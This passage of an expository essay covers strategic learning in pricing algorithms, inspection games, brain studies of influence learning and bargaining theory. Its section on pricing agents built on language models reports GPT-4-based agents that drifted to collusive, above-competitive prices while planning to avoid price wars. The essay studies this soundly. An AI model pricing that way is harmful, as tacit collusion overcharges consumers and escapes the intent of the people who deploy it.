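The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period and left the other to follow its table. The other program cut its own price in the next period, typically by 13%, to about $1.54, if both had been charging $1.78. Most of these price wars ended within five to seven periods. The forced cut usually reduced the seller's discounted profits by 3% to 4%, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish price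 cuts and then return to cooperation.

They also noticed that the program they had forced to cut its price still charged a low price once it regained control, even though its rival's last price was high. They concluded that it must have anticipated the punishment, since it otherwise had no reason to stay low. Anticipating punishment would come close to having a local response model, but the program only looks up the row for its own low price and its rival's high one, and charges the price with the highest number there. A low price could have had the highest number because low prices earned more from that position in the past, so the program could choose it without any expectation about the rival.

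### What the programs had learned

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested the punishment interpretation directly. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, then froze the tables so that the programs kept following them but stopped learning and experimenting. The original pattern reappeared, with the rival's price falling after a forced cut in 1,013 pairs and the cut proving unprofitable in 92%.

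They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, which sends customers to its rival and gives the rival nothing to punish. The rival cut its price anyway in 960 pairs, and the two programs returned to their usual prices just as they had after a cut. This is odd but not decisive, because some well-known punishment strategies react to any departure from the agreed price, including an increase, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic collusion*. They still find it puzzling that programs learn to do this by trial and error.

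The return to high prices has a simpler explanation. With both tables frozen, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso followed these steps from all 225 starting points, and in 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, every path ended at the same prices or the same repeating cycle. Those programs would return there after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found the same thing in 92% of their sessions and described it as cooperation restarting. Since the return is expected under both explanations, it doesn't favor either one. Even pairs of tables filled with random numbers returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, although they took nearly three times as long.

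Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired programs that had trained with different partners. On a scale from 0 for the competitive price to 1 for the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell just as far when the programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price. Calvano and colleagues had tried a similar exchange in 2020 but let the programs keep learning. The programs' profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

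A local response model need only cover particular rivals, so a program could have one and still fail against an unfamiliar rival. The programs' results against their own partners are better evidence. For each program, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable plan against its partner's frozen table, taking into account all of the partner's reactions. On average, this plan would have raised the program's discounted profits by 17.5%. Both programs were already following the best plan in only one pair. A single price cut was unprofitable, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but a longer sequence of price changes was often profitable.

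According to the auditors, prices stay high because the programs stop experimenting before they discover such a sequence. Much of each program's table covers situations the pair rarely reached, and the values there are either the initial ones or the result of a few early trials. Each program therefore has poor information about how its partner would respond to something new, which a response model should supply.

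The main audit trained programs for a fixed two million periods, so some may not have finished learning. Five more pairs, trained until they met the original stopping rule, could still have gained 10.4% on average. Calvano and colleagues had reported an average loss of only 0.2% in their main setting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference to the earlier calculation, which considered only one-step changes from the programs' usual behavior. Their findings cover one simulated market and the simplest form of Q-learning. Programs that use neural networks instead of a table might learn more about their rivals.

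### Genuine and spurious collusion

In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues call collusion *genuine* when sellers keep prices high because retaliation would make a price cut unprofitable. They call it *spurious* when a cut would be profitable but the sellers have failed to learn this. They show the difference in a market where customers buy from the cheaper seller and will pay up to $2 for something that costs $1 to make. The pricing programs have no memory, so they can't retaliate. Programs that experimented at random almost always settled at about $1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Others started with unrealistically high estimates of what each price would earn. They always charged the price with the highest estimate, and switched to another when that estimate fell far enough. These programs settled well above cost, although either seller could have gained by undercutting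 the other.

The programs in the 2026 audit fall somewhere between the two. Their partners' reactions made a single price cut unprofitable, but the programs did not find longer plans that would have been profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call this deterrence incomplete.

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that Q-learning sellers can get stuck at high prices without any punishment. Suppose the two bakeries from the first section use Q-learning to choose between $3.50 and $4. Every cell starts at zero, and both bakeries happen to charge $4 throughout experimentation. Charging $4 after both have charged $4 then has a positive value, while charging $3.50 still has a value of zero because neither bakery has tried it. Once experimentation ends, both will charge $4 forever, even if undercutting would earn more. If both had happened to charge $3.50 throughout,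 they would have gotten stuck at that price instead.

Such a run of luck can be very rare. With 15 prices and a table of zeros, the chance that two sellers both open with a given price is 1 in 225, and they then have to keep choosing it. The proof shows that sellers can get stuck this way and puts a lower limit on the probability, but it doesn't show that this explains most of the high prices in simulations. Chica and colleagues also describe tables that do punish price cuts, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso built two by hand in the same 225-row format. A Q-learning table can therefore hold a real punishment strategy. Researchers have to test more than a program's reaction to a single price cut to find out whether it has learned one.

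### Sellers that never look at their rivals

If threats kept algorithmic prices high, regulators could require sellers to use programs that can't make threats. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) raises this idea and quotes Aaron Roth, a researcher who has studied it with colleagues and doubts that the solution is so simple. "It's hard to figure out what to rule out," he said. Sellers that don't observe their rivals' prices illustrate one reason for his doubt.

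Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study sellers that estimate demand from past sales, charge the price that looks best, and add small random changes in order to keep learning. "Informed" sellers include competitors' prices in their estimates. "Oblivious" sellers use only their own prices and sales. In one of their examples with two sellers, a seller that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* sells, on average,

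2.5 − *p* + 0.4*r*

The competitive price is about 1.56, and the collusive price, which maximizes joint revenue, is about 2.08. In three simulated runs with two oblivious sellers, prices ended near the competitive level in one, near the collusive level in another, and at no clear level in the third.

Two sellers that ignore each other, making no threats or predictions, can reach either the collusive price or the competitive one, depending on how their prices vary. If the two prices always move together, then *r* = *p* and each seller's sales are 2.5 − 0.6*p*. In its own records, customers look less sensitive to its price than they are, and its best price appears to be 2.5/1.2, or about 2.08, which is the collusive price. If the prices vary independently, each seller can estimate the true sensitivity of −1 from its records, and the rival's average price just adds a constant to sales. Each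 seller then responds correctly to the other's average price, and both end up at the competitive price of about 1.56. In Wu and Zeevi's analysis, persistent independent experimentation also makes prices converge to the competitive level.

In a market with both types, however, informed sellers earn more than oblivious ones, which ignore their rivals, and the analysis concludes that every seller does best to be informed. This gives some support to the idea that competition favors sellers with better models of their rivals. But an informed seller only predicts its rivals' next prices and chooses its best price for the coming period, treating those predictions as fixed. Like the Cournot firms, it does not model how its rivals would respond to its own choices.

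### Can a table contain a hidden model?

A defender of the inference might say that a Q-learning table does contain the rival's reactions, in compressed form. An accurate cell includes all the profit that follows a move, so it accounts for how the rival responds. Someone who knew the demand for each product could often recover the rival's behavior from an accurate table. For a given row and column, they would try each of the rival's 15 possible prices and calculate the resulting profit plus 0.95 times the highest value in the next row. If only one price gave the number in the cell, the rival must charge that price after the row's prices. Repeating this for every row would reveal the rival's whole strategy.

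This shows that a table can hold information about a rival that the program can't use separately. Suppose the cost of a unit falls from $1 to 50 cents and the rival behaves as before. A seller with a response model can combine it with the new cost and choose a new price that day. The Q-learning program has to relearn its values through experience, because each one mixes the old cost with the rival's reactions. For the same reason, it can't use the news that the rival bakery's new owner matches every price cut. The reconstruction also needs accurate values, and the audit suggests that many cells are inaccurate for moves the program has rarely tried.

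Q-learning therefore roughly passes the test for responsive behavior, since the programs that Calvano and colleagues rematched adapted to their new partners. It fails both of the first section's tests for a local response model, which require correct predictions about untried moves and quick adjustment to news. The programs missed a 17.5% gain, so a defender could object that they aren't competent enough to count, which is a fair objection to any claim that they reliably find the best response. They still earned far more than competitive profits by interacting with a rival whose next price they never predicted.

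### Pricing agents built on language models

Large language models start with a great deal of information about business from their training text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Before setting each price, an agent received up to 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation, or of the competitor being a computer.

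The agents charged more than the competitive price within 300 periods, and how much more depended on a few words in their instructions. One version told them to explore different strategies but avoid actions that undermine profitability. The other encouraged riskier experiments and reminded them that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold." Over 21 runs with each version, the first led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to a monopolist's. The reminder can't have worked by giving agents new information, because agents given the first version also answered correctly when the researchers asked whether a lower price would sell more. A later check with GPT-5.2, a newer model, also produced prices above the competitive level.

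Unlike a Q-learning table, an agent's notes can state a prediction in words. Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of the 239 came from agents with the first instructions, which also led to the higher prices. But agents' plans may not affect the prices they set. To test this, Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes, and let it choose again. Prices rose by about 4 cents in a market where a unit costs $1. Inserting a plan to undercut the competitor instead lowered prices by about the same amount.

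This sort of experiment could reveal a local response model, but the inserted sentences also contained advice. One began, "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price," before mentioning a price war, and the agent may have just followed that advice. A cleaner test would insert only a prediction, such as "the competitor matches every price cut," and compare its effect with that of "the competitor never reacts."

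The agents' prices also followed their competitors' to some extent. With the first instructions, when a competitor's price was $1 lower in one period, the agent's price was about 10 cents lower in the next, after allowing for the agent's own previous price. With the second, the difference was about 2 cents. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) takes the plans and prices together as evidence that agents avoid cuts partly because they anticipate retaliation. The plans support this, but the price pattern adds little, because the Q-learning programs also cut their prices after a rival's cut even though they had no reliable punishment strategy.

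In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), an agent's stated reasons for its price again included avoiding "potential price wars." Two equally patient agents kept prices above the competitive level, but some differences between agents weakened this effect. A difference in model size did not, and could even help keep prices high, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one's price. The study also tested a plain instruction to avoid collusion, and wording affected the agents' behavior. A Q-learning program cannot take in such an instruction. Language-model agents can receive news about a rival without first losing money, but neither study shows that they have an accurate picture of how a particular rival would respond.

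These experiments give little support to the strongest reading. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them into a cartel, it refused and explained that fixing prices with competitors is illegal in many places. It could evidently discuss market power and its regulators, but the experiment didn't require it to use that knowledge in planning. Fish and colleagues say that nobody yet knows what in a model's training leads it to avoid price wars. If the model learned to avoid them from text, it didn't have to learn this by setting prices. Q-learning programs also reached high profits in the same market with no concept of a price war, although they needed hundreds of thousands of periods and the language models needed no more than 300.

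## An inspector and the people inspected

Competing sellers can both gain from steady, predictable prices, but a regulator and a firm tempted to break the rules have opposed interests. Each does better by guessing the other's next move while hiding its own. Game theorists call this kind of conflict an *inspection game*. Neuroscientists have had people play it for money to find out whether players account for how their own choices affect an opponent.

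### Why neither side can be predictable

Each month a firm decides whether to dump its waste illegally, and at the same time a regulator decides whether to inspect. Dumping saves the firm $20,000. An inspection costs the regulator $10,000 and always catches a violator, which then pays a $100,000 fine to the treasury. An undetected violation costs the regulator $50,000 in cleanup and complaints.

| | Regulator inspects | Regulator doesn't inspect |
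|---|---|---|
| Firm violates | firm −80, regulator −10 | firm +20, regulator −50 |
| Firm complies | firm 0, regulator −10 | firm 0, regulator 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the regulator always inspects, the firm complies and the inspections waste money. If the regulator stops inspecting, the firm starts dumping, which makes inspections worthwhile again. In the only Nash equilibrium, both sides choose at random, with the right probabilities.

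Let *q* be the chance of an inspection. Violating earns the firm 20 − 100*q* on average, and complying earns it nothing. The firm is therefore indifferent when *q* is 20%, violates when *q* is lower, and complies when *q* is higher. Now let *p* be the chance of a violation. Skipping an inspection costs the regulator 50*p* on average, while inspecting costs 10, so the regulator is indifferent when *p* is 20%. When both probabilities are 20%, neither side can gain by changing its own. On average, the firm then gains nothing from violating, and the regulator loses 10 a month.

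Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs. The fine and the savings from dumping determine how often the regulator inspects. The costs of inspections and of undetected violations determine how often the firm violates.

### The Robinson Crusoe fallacy

Suppose the legislature doubles the fine to 200. A firm that still expects an inspection 20% of the time now loses 20 on average by dumping, so it stops. The regulator notices that its inspections no longer find anything and cuts back, and once inspections are rare enough, some dumping resumes. The firm is indifferent again when 20 − 200*q* = 0, so inspections settle at 10%. The regulator's payoffs haven't changed, so it is still indifferent only if the firm violates 20% of the time. Doubling the fine has halved inspections without changing the violation rate. The regulator doesn't save money overall, because its inspections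 cost 1 a month instead of 2 but undetected violations cost it 9 instead of 8.

The political scientist George Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, called treating an opponent who reacts as if it were part of nature the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". Crusoe lived on his island as though he were alone until he found a footprint, and then he began to fortify his house. Tsebelis argued that economists made this mistake when they treated a driver's chance of meeting the police like the chance of rain and concluded that higher fines would reduce speeding. If drivers slow down, the police patrol less, and speeding returns. By the same reasoning, welfare programs that make an honest life more attractive would reduce policing and leave crime unchanged. Reducing violations requires changing the enforcer's payoffs. For example, if an inspection cost the regulator 5 instead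 of 10, the firm would violate only 10% of the time.

The firm can safely treat the inspection rate as independent of its own behavior that month, because the regulator has to decide before it sees what the firm does. The legislature is outside the game but needs to know how the players will react, and it commits the fallacy if it assumes that inspections will stay at 20% after it raises the fine.

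### Objections to Tsebelis's result

Tsebelis agrees that a higher fine reduces violations at first. How long the reduction lasts depends on how freely the regulator can adjust its inspections. Suppose the regulator always spends its whole budget, which pays for inspections in 15% of months. A firm then gains 5 on average by dumping if the fine is 100, but loses 10 if the fine is 200. Because the inspection rate stays at 15% even when firms dump less, the higher fine continues to deter them.

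The result also depends on the regulator's costs. Suppose the cost of an inspection varies from month to month between 5 and 15, with every value equally likely, and only the regulator knows it in advance. The regulator will inspect when the cost is low. The firm is still indifferent only if the regulator inspects 20% of the time, which means whenever the cost is below 7. For the regulator to break even at 7, the firm must violate 14% of the time, since 50 × 0.14 = 7. After the fine doubles, the regulator inspects only when the cost is below 6, and violations fall to 12%. A higher fine would also reduce violations if the regulator kept some of the money, because it would then gain more from catching a violation.

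Tsebelis (1993) later defended his result in *Penalty and Crime* with two more models. In one, both sides were uncertain about each other, and in the second, they had more than two options. Penalties still had no effect on crime in either model. The example with varying costs shows that this doesn't hold for every kind of uncertainty, although doubling the fine has only a small effect there too.

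A firm that is indifferent between dumping and complying also has no obvious reason to dump exactly 20% of the time. Tsebelis answers that nobody has to calculate or randomize. The same frequencies can emerge if drivers and police officers compare how well their options have worked and switch to whichever has worked better. If he is right, both sides can reach the equilibrium without modeling each other, though such adjustments can also circle around it without settling.

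The evidence Tsebelis cites is thin. A 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences could not confirm that penalties deter crime. He calls this indirect support for his result, but research too weak to detect an effect can't show that no effect exists.

### Announcing the inspection rate

In the equilibrium, the regulator loses 10 per firm each month, whatever the fine. It can do better by committing to an inspection rate and letting firms see it. Suppose it announces that a public lottery will select 21 of every 100 firms each month, and that it has no power to skip an inspection. A violation then earns a firm 20 − 21 = −1 on average, so firms comply. The regulator's expected loss falls to 2.1 per firm, the cost of the inspections. This makes the regulator a Stackelberg leader, and it can now benefit from a higher fine. With a fine of 200, it could inspect 11% of firms and lose only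 1.1 per firm.

A regulator that only promises to inspect will be tempted to stop once firms comply, because every inspection then finds nothing and skipping them would save 2.1 per firm. Firms that foresee this will go on dumping. Tsebelis considers a case in which the police are fully rational and the public just reacts to them, which he relates to Stackelberg. He argues that an inspection rate above the equilibrium can't last, because the police will want to cut back when violations stop. That is true of police who are free to change their minds. The lottery prevents the regulator from changing its mind, so violations stay at zero instead of returning to 20%.

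To calculate the right inspection rate, the regulator has to know the firms' response function. All the firms violate if the rate is below 20%, and none do if it is above. Raising the rate from 19% to 21% lowers the chance of a violation from 1 to 0, which is about as much power as Dahl's measure allows. The best commitment, unlike the equilibrium, depends directly on the regulator's leverage.

Even so, a regulator could find a good rate by trial and error, as the baker did with her prices. At 10%, every firm would violate, and the regulator would lose 46 per firm each month. At 30% it would lose 3, and at 21% it would lose 2.1. A regulator that knew how much firms save by dumping and how large the fine is could avoid the expensive trials.

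### Three ways to learn the game

In the laboratory version, an employer decides whether to inspect, and an employee decides whether to work or shirk. The employee earns 50 cents if she works when the employer inspects or shirks when he doesn't. The employer earns $1 if he doesn't inspect and she works, and 25 cents if he inspects and she shirks. Otherwise, each earns nothing. In equilibrium, the employee works 20% of the time and the employer inspects half the time.

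An employee who plays this game repeatedly could learn from experience in several ways. With *reinforcement learning*, she keeps a value V for each action and, after using it, moves the value toward the reward R that she received:

V ← V + η(R − V)

Here η is the learning rate. This is a simpler relative of the pricing programs' method, without separate rows for different situations.

With *fictitious play*, she tracks the employer's choices instead. Let *n* be her estimate of the chance that he won't inspect, and let N be 1 if he didn't inspect this time and 0 if he did. She updates

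*n* ← *n* + η(N − *n*)

and then works if she thinks an inspection is more likely than not.

*Influence learning* adds what fictitious play leaves out, the effect of her own choice on him:

*n* ← *n* + η(N − *n*) + κ(W − *w*)

Here W is 1 if she worked and 0 if she shirked, and *w* is her estimate of the probability the employer gave to her working. If she works when he expected her to shirk, he will probably become more trusting and inspect less. The weight κ sets how strongly she allows for this. She can't observe what he expects, but she can infer it from his behavior, since an employer who seldom inspects must expect her to work.

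Suppose she puts the probability *n* that the employer won't inspect at 0.60. She works anyway, he inspects, and she earns 50 cents. Reinforcement learning raises the value of working because working just earned her money. With η at 0.2, fictitious play lowers *n* to 0.48, so an inspection now seems slightly more likely than not, and she should work again. Influence learning also takes into account that the employer is likely to relax after seeing her work. If she believes he saw only a 30% chance that she would work, and κ is 0.1, this adds 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, which raises *n* to 0.55, and she should shirk.

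An influence learner has a small local response model, because her forecast of the employer's next move depends on her own last move. She uses it only to correct that forecast, then chooses whatever pays best in the coming round. She doesn't work today to lull the employer so that she can shirk tomorrow. Hampton's doctoral thesis, *Model-Based Decision Making in the Human Brain* (2007), leaves open whether players could use what they know about their influence in that way, for instance by building a reputation or committing to a strategy.

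### Influence learning in the brain

In *Neural correlates of mentalizing-related computations during strategic interactions in humans*, Hampton, Bossaerts and O'Doherty (2008) scanned players' brains during the game to see whether activity followed the quantities in the influence rule. Hampton's thesis describes the experiment in detail. Sixteen pairs played against each other, with one member of each pair in the scanner, and the researchers excluded one pair for colluding.

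Influence learning described the players' choices best, but by a small margin. Hampton fitted each rule to a player's first 70 trials and used it to predict the last 30. Influence learning assigned a typical probability of about 51.0% to the choices players actually made, compared with 50.4% for fictitious play, 50.3% for reinforcement learning and 50% for a coin flip. No rule could do very well, since players in this game have good reason to be unpredictable.

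The scans measured changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of brain cells. In the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the middle of the forehead, activity followed the reward that the influence model predicted for the chosen action. In part of the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain, it followed the difference between the influence a player expected to have and the influence the player actually had. The most telling comparison was between switching actions and repeating one. Under influence learning, switching has a higher expected reward, on average, than repeating, while the other two rules imply the opposite. Medial prefrontal activity in players in the employee's role was higher when they switched than when they repeated, as influence learning predicted.

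In *A causal account of the brain network computations underlying strategic social behavior*, Hill and colleagues (2017) used magnetic pulses to temporarily suppress activity in the right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the ear. Afterwards, both the players' choices and their brain activity showed weaker signs of the calculations involved in influence learning. The connection between this area and the medial prefrontal cortex also weakened. This is better evidence than a scan alone that the area contributes to these calculations, because brain activity can follow a calculation without contributing to it.

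### Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex

If influence learning depends on the medial prefrontal cortex, people with damage there should play differently. Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues (2026), in *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage*, tested 33 such patients, 16 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, and 73 healthy people. All of them played 150 rounds as the employee against a computer program that they believed was another participant.

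The patients with prefrontal damage earned as much as the others. The results were about eight times as likely if the groups' earnings were equal as if they differed, and about nine times as likely if the groups gave equal weight to their own influence, the κ in the rule above. The patients with prefrontal damage took longer to choose, apparently because they needed more evidence before deciding. The activity that Hampton and colleagues had seen in this region may therefore reflect something other than the calculation of influence. Alternatively, other areas may have taken over in the two or more years since the damage, or undamaged tissue nearby may have been enough, since the prefrontal injuries averaged only about 2.3 cubic centimeters. Hsieh and colleagues got much the same results when they included only the 17 patients with damage on both sides.

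Across all three groups, players with a higher κ earned more (correlation 0.52). This is the most direct support in these studies for the idea that modeling one's influence makes an agent more competent. But the researchers had designed the opponent, a computer program, so that influence play was the best strategy. The program tracked how often the participant worked and responded to it, so anyone who anticipated that response had an advantage. Players with a high κ would have earned nothing extra against an employer who inspected at random. However, the researchers based the program's settings on the average play of real people in an earlier experiment.

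The evidence that participants used influence learning is weaker. Hsieh and colleagues compared models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes poor fit and each adjustable number in the model, so lower scores are better. The average scores were 306.28 for influence learning, 307.42 for reinforcement learning and 308.37 for fictitious play. Statisticians usually treat a difference of less than 2 as negligible, so we can't tell from a typical participant's choices and response times which rule that person followed. Over all 122 participants, the gap between influence learning and reinforcement learning adds up to 139 points, which would be overwhelming if everyone played the same way. But a minority who relied strongly on influence learning could produce the same total, and people do seem to vary. In another set of strategic games, *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*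 found that most people could adapt to opponents whose sophistication changed, though individuals differed considerably.

### What a good fit leaves open

Even a much larger gap would only show that influence learning described people's choices better than the other rules on the list. Suppose an employee tends to be rewarded for shirking after she has worked, and for working after she has shirked. She could learn this by storing four numbers, one for each combination of her last choice and her next one, and updating them from her rewards as the pricing programs did. She would learn to alternate without representing the employer at all. Hsieh and colleagues treat alternation as a marker of influence play, so their model would probably give her a high κ. The reinforcement learner in their comparison didn't track its own previous choice, so it couldn't have learned this pattern. A good fit shows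 that people act *as if* they used the rule, as with the conduct that economists estimate from prices and costs.

After the game, participants rated statements about how they had played. On average, patients with prefrontal damage rated "I tried to influence my opponent's choice" above the midpoint of the scale. Some players evidently think about their influence, or recognize the idea when someone suggests it. By contrast, the managers who rarely mentioned rivals' reactions had answered open questions, without a list of strategies to choose from.

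Brain data can rule out some alternatives. If brain activity follows a quantity found only in the influence model, the four-number learner becomes less plausible, unless some simpler quantity rises and falls with it. Stimulation can show that an area contributes to a behavior, but not what the area represents. To show that, researchers would have to alter the represented reaction itself. They can sometimes do this in software, but no current method can do it in a person.

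Researchers can, however, change what people believe about an opponent. In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) had people play repeated games against programs that reasoned about the player's beliefs. Some participants thought they were playing against each other, and others thought they were gambling, as in a casino. Those who believed they faced a person beat the more sophisticated programs, while the others lost to them. A learner that stored only its rewards would have played the same way under both descriptions. Believing they had an opponent may have made people more attentive, but it probably also led them to use a model of how someone else thinks that they already had before the first round.

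Such a model need not be specific to people. *Dissecting functional contributions of the social brain to strategic behavior* (Konovalov, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared opponents that reacted to the player with opponents that didn't, using both human and non-human opponents. Most of the brain areas associated with social thinking responded to any opponent that reacted, human or not. People may therefore have a fairly general ability to learn how something responds to their moves. That ability would help an inspector facing a new industry, but it is far from knowing what would happen if the inspector gained the power to set the fines.

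## Negotiators with alternatives to an agreement

Unlike the players in the inspection game, who mainly had to avoid being predictable, two negotiators can both gain from a deal and can say openly what they want. They still disagree about how to divide the gains, and the division depends partly on what each would have if the talks failed.

A party's *outside option* is what it gets if the two sides don't agree. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark that ranks language models as negotiators, calls this by a common name, the "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". A deal is worth making only if it gives each party more than its alternative would.

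### What it is worth to weaken the other side

Suppose two firms can earn $100 together and have to agree on how to divide it. The first would get *x* and the second 100 − *x*. If they fail to agree, they get d₁ and d₂ from their outside options.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash listed conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. No other split should be better for both parties. Parties in identical positions should get the same. The units in which we measure each party's satisfaction shouldn't matter, and neither should removing possible deals that the parties wouldn't have chosen anyway. Nash proved that only one rule meets all these conditions, which is to choose the split that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains from agreeing:

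(*x* − d₁) × (100 − *x* − d₂)

If each dollar is worth the same to a firm however many it already has, the two gains always add up to 100 − d₁ − d₂, the surplus from agreeing. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Each firm therefore gets its outside option plus half the surplus:

*x* = d₁ + (100 − d₁ − d₂)/2 = 50 + (d₁ − d₂)/2

| Outside options | Surplus | Split |
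|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 60 | 50 and 50 |
| 40 and 20 | 40 | 60 and 40 |
| 20 and 0 | 80 | 60 and 40 |

The first firm gains $10 by raising its own outside option from 20 to 40, and it gains the same $10 by cutting the other firm's from 20 to 0. Under the formula, each dollar cut from the other side's outside option is therefore worth 50 cents to the firm that cuts it. A manufacturer negotiating with a parts supplier could profitably pay up to $10 to have the supplier's only other customer buy elsewhere, even though this adds nothing to what the two can earn together. If the talks fail, however, the manufacturer gains $20 from having improved its own alternative but nothing from having weakened the supplier's.

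A firm only has to work out the split unless it can change either side's outside option, in which case it also needs to know how the split would respond. The ways to do this are often outside the negotiation, with other customers, banks or courts. The firm therefore needs broader knowledge than a Stackelberg leader, which needs only the slope of the follower's response, although what the firm needs to know still concerns one counterpart and one deal.

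The price also depends on how the parties bargain. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analyzed two parties who take turns making offers while delay eats into the value of a deal. If the parties keep fractions δ₁ and δ₂ of that value after each round of delay, the party that makes the first offer gets a share of

(1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

If both fractions are 0.9, the first party gets about 53%. If the second party is less patient and its fraction is only 0.8, the first party gets about 71%. A party can exploit the other side's impatience just as it can exploit a poor outside option.

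In Rubinstein's game, however, an outside option helps a party only if it is better than the deal the party would otherwise get. Suppose offers follow each other so quickly that each firm expects about $50. A firm that could get $40 elsewhere can't credibly threaten to leave, so raising its alternative from $20 to $40 gains it nothing. Cutting the other firm's alternative from $20 to zero gains it nothing for the same reason. A negotiator who always used Nash's formula would therefore sometimes pay too much for leverage. The formula fits better when d₁ and d₂ are what the parties live on during a dispute, such as strike pay.

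### Harsanyi on costs and Schelling on commitment

The economist John Harsanyi connected bargaining to power in a 1962 article on the measurement of social power. He thought Dahl's measure left out what it costs A to try to influence B and what it costs B to refuse. He called the second cost the strength of A's power. When Dahl's teacher threatens to fail Jones, M is 0.98 whether carrying out the threat would cost the teacher nothing or his job, but Harsanyi would count these as different amounts of power. If Jones can also threaten the teacher, for instance with a complaint to the dean, the outcome depends on bargaining between them, which Harsanyi analyzed using Nash's theory.

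The costs in Harsanyi's account are *opportunity costs*, the value of what a party gives up. When both firms have outside options worth $20 and split the money evenly, each would lose $30 by refusing the deal. If the second firm's alternative falls to zero, it would lose $50 by refusing an even split, while the first would still lose $30. Nash's solution then gives the first firm $60 and the second $40, so that each would lose $40 by refusing. To work out its power in this sense, a negotiator needs to know what each side stands to lose and how likely the other is to comply.

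The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), explained how negotiators can gain by limiting their own choices. In one of his examples, a buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than a certain price. Suppose the first of our two firms bets $60 that it won't accept less than $79. If it accepted $78, it would have only $18 after paying the bet, less than the $20 it could get elsewhere. The second firm can now choose between $21 from the deal and $20 from its outside option, so it should agree.

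A threat is also a commitment, because it binds a party to do something it would rather not do if the other side refuses. A threat works only if the other side knows about it and believes it. If it works, it never has to be carried out, so the party may lose nothing by making it. If both firms bind themselves to demand $79, they can't agree, and each is left with $20.

A commitment also makes misjudging the other side more costly. A demand for $81 would leave the second firm with only $19, so it would walk away. The first firm would then get $20 instead of the $50 it could have had without the bet. Even the demand for $79 might fail against a person, because people often refuse deals they find insulting. *Information Bargaining* (2025) cites a 1982 finding that ideas of distributive justice can significantly undermine strategic power when one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

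### Splitting the difference

Negotiators might try to avoid modeling their leverage by always proposing an even split. This rule has advantages. *Information Bargaining* cites an analysis of a large dataset in which people accepted equal splits more often and more quickly than slightly unequal ones. An even split is also Nash's solution when both firms have outside options of 20.

The rule does worse when the outside options differ. A firm that could get $40 elsewhere settles for $50 when Nash's formula would give it $60. If it could get $60 elsewhere, the formula would give it $70, and an even split is worse for it than no deal. If instead the other firm could get $60 elsewhere, that firm will reject an even split, and the firm with the rule will end up with $20 instead of the $30 it could have had.

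Meeting halfway between the two opening offers is riskier because the other side can exploit it. If one firm asks for $60 and the other offers $40, they meet at $50, but an offer of $10 would lower the price to $35. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites research on people showing that the first offer shifts the other side's reference point and predicts the final price.

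A more sophisticated rule is to add half the surplus to each side's outside option, which gives Nash's split without requiring the negotiator to predict how the other side will react. But the negotiator must know both outside options, and each side has a reason to exaggerate its own. A firm that successfully claims an alternative worth $40 instead of $20 gets $60 rather than $50. The rule also treats the outside options as fixed. If a firm could raise its own from $20 to $40 for $5, a negotiator who only followed the rule would miss a net gain of $5. Adding another rule, "get a competing offer before you negotiate", would capture that gain. Good rules can therefore replace much of a negotiator's knowledge of leverage, as long as the situation resembles those they were designed for.

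### How people learn that they have influence

Real negotiators often don't know at first whether their refusals will have any effect. In *Humans use forward thinking to exploit social controllability* (Na, Chung and colleagues, 2021), 48 people in a brain scanner and 1,342 online had to learn this from experience. In each round, a new partner proposed a split of $20. If the participant accepted, both got their shares, and if not, neither got anything. Participants believed the partners belonged to two teams, but a computer made all the offers.

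With one team, rejecting an offer raised the next one by $0, $1 or $2 with equal probability, and accepting an offer lowered the next one in the same way, within limits of $1 and $9. With the other team, offers were random regardless of the participant's choices. Nobody told participants about this difference.

Influence over the first team was worth a lot. Suppose every offer changes by exactly $1, the average. Someone who accepts all 40 offers, starting at $5, soon gets only $1 per round and earns $50 in total. Someone who rejects the first four offers, then alternates between accepting $9 and rejecting $8, earns $162.

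The scanned participants discovered their influence. Offers averaged $5.90 from the team they could influence and $4.80 from the other, and the online results were similar. Participants rejected about half the offers in both conditions, but they rejected 28% of offers of $7 or more when they had influence, compared with 8% when they had none.

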